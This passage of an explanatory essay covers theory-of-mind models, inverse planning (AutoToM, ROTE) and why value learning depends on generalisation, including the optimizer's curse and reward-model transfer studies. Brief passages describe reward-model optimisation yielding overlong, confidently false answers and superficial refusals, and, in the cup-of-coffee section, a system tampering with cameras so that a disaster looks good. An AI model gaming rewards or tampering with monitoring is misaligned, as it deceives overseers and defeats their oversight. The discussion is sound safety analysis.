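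This may be because Psych-101 contains tens of thousands of people but only 160 experiments, which means many training agents and relatively few environments. When Oh and Gobet trained on growing shares of the data, each doubling helped less than the one before. But every share included all 160 experiments, so they measured only the value of adding people. They suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more.

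They also tested the shortcut objection on 27 experiments by measuring how much of each model's advantage over chance remained after they removed part of the text.

| What the model could read | Advantage over chance that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Earlier choices, with placeholders for what the participant saw and for the results | −12% |
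| Earlier choices only | −26% |

The trained models clearly used what participants saw and what happened after each choice. This answers part of the critics' objection, although Oh and Gobet didn't run these tests on Centaur itself. The negative scores need caution, because a model that merely lacked information could still score zero by giving every option the same probability. A score below zero means that the model put too much probability on options participants didn't choose, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in its training data. To find out how much earlier choices can predict, researchers would have to train a model on those choices alone.

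Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that these models don't explain how people choose. They suggest using the models to estimate how predictable people are in a particular experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories still fail to predict. They consider those estimates trustworthy only for the types of experiment in the training data.

### Language models inside an inverse planner

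Another approach keeps Bayes' rule and uses a language model for the parts of an inverse planner that are hard to write by hand. In early versions, such as BIP-ALM and LIMP, researchers decide which mental states matter and how they connect, and the language model helps with the inference.

This works well only if the hand-written structure fits the problem. In their AutoToM study, Zhang and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-4o as the language model. On MMToM, BIP-ALM scored 76.7 per cent and GPT-4o alone scored 44.0. On MuMA-ToM, where several people interact, BIP-ALM scored only 33.9, while GPT-4o alone scored 63.6 and LIMP scored 76.6.

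AutoToM therefore has the language model choose the structure as well:

1. The language model extracts the events, actions and statements from a story.
2. It proposes the fewest hidden variables that might answer the question, such as what somebody saw and believed.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely an action is given a goal and a belief.
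4. A program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier event and tries again.

It scores each version of the model as follows:

score = −H − α × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all possible answers are equally probable. The constant α sets the penalty for a more complicated model.

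In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM's first model included only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believed. It gave a probability of 0.5 that she believed the roses were fresh, which is no better than a guess. AutoToM then added her goal and her action, so it could use her starting the bouquet as evidence that she believed the roses were fresh.

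| Question set | GPT-4o alone (%) | AutoToM (%) | AutoToM with a hand-written structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

Choosing the structure automatically lowered scores by at most about four points compared with writing it by hand. MMToM, the benchmark where AutoToM gained the most, passed Zhong and colleagues' audit, but ToMi and Hi-ToM failed it.

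### What is learned and what is assumed in AutoToM

AutoToM assumes Bayes' rule, a fixed set of possible variables, and certain links between them, for example that what people see affects what they believe. The language model supplies everything else, including the rationality model. GPT-4o estimates how likely a person with a given goal and belief is to take a given action, without an explicit Boltzmann rule or a fitted β.

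Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o was fairly good at predicting actions from mental states, but the mental states it inferred from actions didn't match those predictions. AutoToM avoids this mismatch by construction, because it takes GPT-4o's predictions and infers mental states from them with Bayes' rule. GPT-4o may still predict differently when the same kind of choice appears in a different story, and Bayes' rule would carry those differences into the inferred mental states.

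The score also increases when AutoToM's inference is more certain, whether or not it is right. Suppose AutoToM is used to explain why the woman with the mug walks past the window every morning. If its first model includes a liking for the view but not a false belief about the passage, the inference might be certain enough to end the search before the belief is added. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes leaves out a relevant mental state, and that its probabilities can be inaccurate when several explanations are similar.

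AutoToM also depends on the quality of its language model. Zhong and colleagues ran it with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 56.9 per cent on MMToM. The Qwen model alone scored 45.0 per cent, so the added structure still helped. But after reinforcement learning on most of MMToM's questions, the same model scored 83.3 per cent on the rest without any planner.

The trained model had an advantage because it had been trained on the same kind of question, while AutoToM needed no such training. A fairer comparison would use situations new to both, but Zhong and colleagues didn't include AutoToM in their tests on new cases. So we can't tell from this comparison whether a language model trained on such questions generalises better than a planner built around one that wasn't.

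### Programs instead of mental states

ROTE, the program-writing system from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, uses a language model's learned knowledge of everyday routines. It replaces an inverse planner's assumption that people pursue goals with the assumption that a short program can describe what a person does.

If the coffee machine has always stood by the window, ROTE can keep both "walk to the coffee machine" and "walk to the window" as possible programs, whereas a network may learn only the shortcut. But if the language model never writes the correct program, Bayes' rule can't recover it.

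ROTE outperformed rival methods in simulation, but this doesn't show that its programs would still predict behaviour after the reason for it changes. The program "step aside if the robot comes within a metre" would have stopped describing the woman once she relied on the delivery robot's brakes. ROTE could observe her for a few days and switch to "stand still". To predict in advance how she would respond to weaker brakes, it would need a program that depends on her beliefs about the brakes.

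## Why value learning depends on generalisation

The delivery robot finds out within seconds whether it was right that the woman would step aside. It may never find out whether it was right about what she wants. Value learning means building a system that infers what people want and acts on the inference. The argument that such a system depends on generalisation has four premises:

1. A useful system will act in situations that its training data doesn't contain.
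2. In those situations it must know what people want, because copying what they did is no longer enough.
3. A system that searches for the best option tends to find options that its value model overrates.
4. Errors about values are harder to notice than errors about physics, because no later observation simply reveals the right value.

If all four are true, a model's accuracy on familiar behaviour is only weak evidence that a system can safely act on the model. Much of the argument comes from Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* and an essay by Steinhardt and Evans on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of reward functions from behaviour.

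### Leaving familiar situations

Christiano accepts that some systems can avoid the problem. In a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubts that such a model will work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because the consequences of those decisions aren't confined to a simple domain.

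AI systems also have different options from people. Steinhardt and Evans point out that software would never perform most of the actions in videos and books. Even for a task that both perform, such as driving, it is hard to use records of people from the 1930s to improve a self-driving car.

The premise is therefore true of ambitious systems but not of all useful ones. A robot that carries parcels along one corridor may rarely meet anything new. Developers could build only systems like this, but they would give up much of what people hope for from AI, including decisions better than those of the best human experts. Recordings of experts contain few examples of such decisions.

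### Why copying isn't enough

Christiano's "easy" goal inference problem is to work out, at least roughly, what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers the problem far from solved.

The table lists what the person would do in every possible situation, so the system never has to generalise about behaviour. But the table only lets it act as the person would, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it has to identify which actions are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair".

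The woman walks past the window because she wrongly thinks the passage is closed, and a robot that copied her would do the same. A robot that knew she wanted coffee and was wrong about the passage would instead tell her it was open.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated what happens when the error model is wrong. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One program assumes she is rational apart from random errors. Another allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards extra weight, which can make people procrastinate.

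After Alice puts the task off for six days, the program that assumes rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finishes the task on the ninth day, that probability returns to roughly where it started, because the program now treats her whole record as noisy. The program that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the first program might have removed the task from her calendar on day six.

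Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observing more behaviour can't settle which actions are mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the usual rationality models are much simpler than the real relationship between preferences and behaviour.

Still, copying may achieve more than the premise suggests. A system that did what a careful expert would do, only faster and more cheaply, would be very useful. Steinhardt and Evans also discuss predicting what people would choose after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, which is still imitation, but of better decisions. They think it would be challenging to turn this idea into practical algorithms that learn safely. Such predictions would also require generalisation, since people rarely think that hard about a decision and hardly ever about one that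 nobody has faced before.

### How a search finds overrated options

Suppose a system chooses among options that are all worth zero. It estimates each option's value with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and it picks the option with the highest estimate.

| Number of options | Average estimate for the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
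| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The true value is always zero, so each figure is the size of the overestimate. The system picks the option whose value it overestimates most, as the delivery robot did when it chose among 20 ways of cutting in front of the woman. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

When all the options are equally good, the overestimate is largest, but the system loses nothing whichever it chooses. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. According to corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), with three options it falls from 0.85 when the values are equal to 0.54 when neighbouring values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. At a spacing of 3, the system picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore worst when there are many options, their values are close together and the estimates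 are poor.

Smith and Winkler also propose a Bayesian remedy that scales back each estimate according to how unreliable it is. Suppose the true values and the errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in the estimates is then error, so the system should halve every estimate. With 100 options, the highest estimate averages 3.5. Halving it gives about 1.8, which is that option's average true value.

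However, the system needs information about how large its errors are. Suppose 90 of the options are familiar, with errors of 1 as before, and 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of 3. A system without this information will halve every estimate.

| | Best-looking familiar option | Best-looking unfamiliar option |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Average estimate after halving | 1.7 | 2.4 |
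| True value, on average | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The system will usually choose the unfamiliar option and get less than a third of the value it could have had. If it could estimate how large its errors were, it would divide the unfamiliar estimates by ten and usually choose a familiar option instead. To avoid the curse, the system therefore needs to identify where its estimates are inaccurate, even if it can't make them accurate everywhere.

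Something similar can happen when developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reward model learns from raters' comparisons of one range of answers, but training moves the language model towards a different range, where the reward model may be less accurate. For example, the reward model may have learned that longer answers tend to be better, so training produces needlessly long ones. Training can also produce confident but false answers and superficial refusals.

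This is a tendency that may not hold in every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. For example, a search among a few well-understood options may do no harm.

### A ball and a cup of coffee

Suppose a robot predicts that a ball will land four metres away, but it lands 4.3 metres away. Anyone with a tape measure can see that the prediction was 30 centimetres out. The robot can repeat this a thousand times and learn from every throw.

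Now suppose the robot predicts that the woman would be happier if it delivered coffee to every desk, so that nobody had to walk to the kitchen. It starts doing this, and she drinks the coffee and says thank you. The robot may have been right, but she may only be polite, or may not yet have noticed that she hardly talks to her colleagues any more. The deliveries may also have made her prefer staying at her desk, in which case it is unclear whether her old or new preferences should count.

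An engineer can ask the woman, and her answer is useful evidence, but it isn't a measurement of the right value, whereas 4.3 metres is a measurement of where the ball landed. An error about the woman is also harder to notice. If the robot misjudges the ball, it fails to catch it, but it can misjudge the woman and still deliver the coffee as planned, so nothing appears to have gone wrong.

This is a difference of degree. A flaw in a bridge can stay hidden for decades, whereas people often complain at once when a machine does something they dislike. But they can complain only about what they notice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that searches for actions leading to futures that look good on camera. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The system might well choose one of them, and people watching the cameras would see nothing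 wrong.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

A model can also predict behaviour well while being wrong about values. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, somebody does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which he enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model in which he is working towards the goal, but which gets two days wrong for other reasons, is right only 98 per cent of the time, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the wrong one. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the chosen model would predict that he would ignore it.

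Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that richer data would expose the error, because the way somebody does a boring task often shows what the task is for. They think this is reasonable but not certain. They note that language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on the tree structures that linguists expect.

The shortcut would at least reveal the mistake about the boring task, but Steinhardt and Evans also give a harder example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model that assumes he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many situations, including ones he has never been in. Yet most people wouldn't want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They would draw on what they know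 about addiction, which can't be learned from Bob's behaviour alone. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Researchers can measure part of the problem by training a reward model on one set of human judgements and testing it on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each dataset contains pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

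The table shows how often models based on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, picked the better answer in the helpfulness tests. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 (%) | Tested on Anthropic Helpful (%) | Tested on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

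A developer who tested the HelpSteer3 model only on HelpSteer3 would see an accuracy of 79.3 per cent. On Anthropic Helpful, the model scored 61.0 per cent, while a model trained on that dataset scored 72.6 per cent. The HelpSteer3 model's advantage over guessing was therefore about half the other model's.

Across all six datasets and two families of language model, training on a different dataset lowered performance by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. Losses were common, but on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, models trained on other datasets did better than the model trained on it.

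Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in several ways, including their questions, answer styles and judging rules. UltraFeedback's labels, for instance, come from GPT-4 rather than people. The test therefore mixes covariate shift with response shift. A model that had learned one group's preferences perfectly would still score lower if another group wanted something different, so part of the drop in score may not be due to model error.

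They also ran a small test in which reward models had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers. The models were trained on labels from a weaker model, because the study was mainly about whether strong models can learn from weaker ones. With ordinary training, the model trained on UltraFeedback chose correctly 53.6 per cent of the time and the model trained on HelpSteer3 45.2 per cent.

Choosing among several answers is harder than comparing two. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four answers to the same question in different styles, then wrote a request that only one of them suited. One request was for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Of 24 reward models, the best was right 70.0 per cent of the time with two answers and 49.3 per cent with four. The study doesn't compare familiar with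 unfamiliar data, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar data, but it does show that a reward model can score respectably on pairs and still choose wrongly among four answers about half of the time.

Much smaller changes also cause errors. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models were brittle when researchers edited the text without changing its meaning or the correct ranking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that replacing some words with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 per cent in one experiment. But random words can make a good answer worse, so some of that drop may be justified.

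A model that is more accurate than another on familiar data may still generalise worse. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of reward model built from the same language models and training data. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of an answer. An implicit one uses the probability the network assigns to the answer, relative to the probability it assigned before training. The implicit models often did worse on familiar data and on paraphrased or translated answers, but they did as well as the explicit models or better on mathematics and code.

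An average can also hide a consistent failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model with high overall accuracy can still fail on certain kinds of request or for a minority of raters. If that minority supplied 5 per cent of the comparisons, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 95 per cent.

### Do language models already know what people value?

Language models train on so much writing about people that they may already have learned human values well enough, including for many situations that would have been new to a smaller system.

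Le and colleagues tried a training method that penalises a reward model for moving too far from the original language model's internal representations. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from a weaker model, the method raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent. The original model seems to have contained useful information that ordinary training partly overwrote.

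But 61.2 per cent is well below the 72.6 per cent scored by the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. With the same method, a Qwen model scored 56.8 per cent on this test, less than the 59.4 per cent scored by the weaker model that supplied the labels. A network can contain information about what people value without using it to calculate the score that training then maximises.

These language models are fairly small, and larger ones may transfer better. Value learning would still depend on generalisation, and researchers would have to show that the larger models generalise well to unfamiliar situations, including ones that a system found by searching for a high score. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and he is concerned with what safety requires beyond that.

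### Asking when uncertain

A system could stay uncertain about what people want and ask them. Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question and 100 for acting on a wrong preference. If asking would always reveal the right answer, the system should ask whenever it estimates that the chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent.

This works only if the system is uncertain in the right cases. After the woman's fifth trip past the window, the planner that didn't include a false belief as a possible explanation assigned a 99.6 per cent probability to her enjoying the view, so it wouldn't ask her. A planner that did include it would still assign a probability of about 22 per cent to her enjoying the view after ten trips, so it would ask, and she could explain.

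Developers can also train several value models and have the system ask for guidance when the models disagree. This catches errors that only some of the models make but misses errors they all share, which are likely if they were all trained on the same comparisons.

A system that asks people what they want still has to interpret their answers. Christiano's argument allows the system to ask clarifying questions, and he still thinks it needs a model of human error. People can say fairly reliably whether they want tea or coffee, but less reliably whether they would like living in a redesigned city, because their answer depends on how well they can imagine the city and on how the system describes it.

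Asking the person is still valuable because it can reveal beliefs and reasons that their behaviour doesn't. It is most useful when the person understands the options and the system is already somewhat uncertain.

### Acting cautiously

A system that can't ask can still be careful in unfamiliar cases. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter allowed for more possible movements when people stopped behaving as it predicted. In the example with 100 options, scaling back the estimates for unfamiliar options by the right amount would have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that developers training language models watch for unusually high rewards and for how far the model has moved from its starting point.

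But caution requires the system to recognise an unfamiliar case, and the woman's walk past the window didn't look like one.

The system also needs a safe default for when people's preferences are unclear. A quadcopter can keep its distance, but a medical assistant that withholds advice may leave a patient untreated. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that the system should preserve people's ability to choose for themselves, even if they end up with less of what they want. That seems sensible in many cases, but the system would still need to know which choices matter to people.

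Caution also makes a system less useful. It leads the system to give up some good options because it can't tell them from overrated ones, most often in the new situations where people might want its help. A delivery robot may have to wait a few extra seconds, but a system designing a city would face new situations most of the time, so it would have to either leave most decisions to people or accept more risk.

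### When people have no settled answer

The argument so far assumes that there is a right answer about what people want. Christiano himself doubts this, and thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it. The woman may have no view about a city without offices until somebody describes one, and two fair descriptions might lead her to different views.

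If so, a value learner can't be wrong about her preference in such a case, because she has none. But a reward model scores every option, whether or not anyone has a settled view of it, and a search will select options with high scores. The score also can't be checked, because there is no right answer to compare it with.

People already have clear views about many new cases. They don't need a settled philosophy to object to a system that tampers with cameras to make a disaster look like a success. Where people are undecided, they may still care about how the decision is made, for example whether they have time to think and whether they can reverse it later. A system could try to learn those preferences instead, although it would have to generalise them to new cases too.
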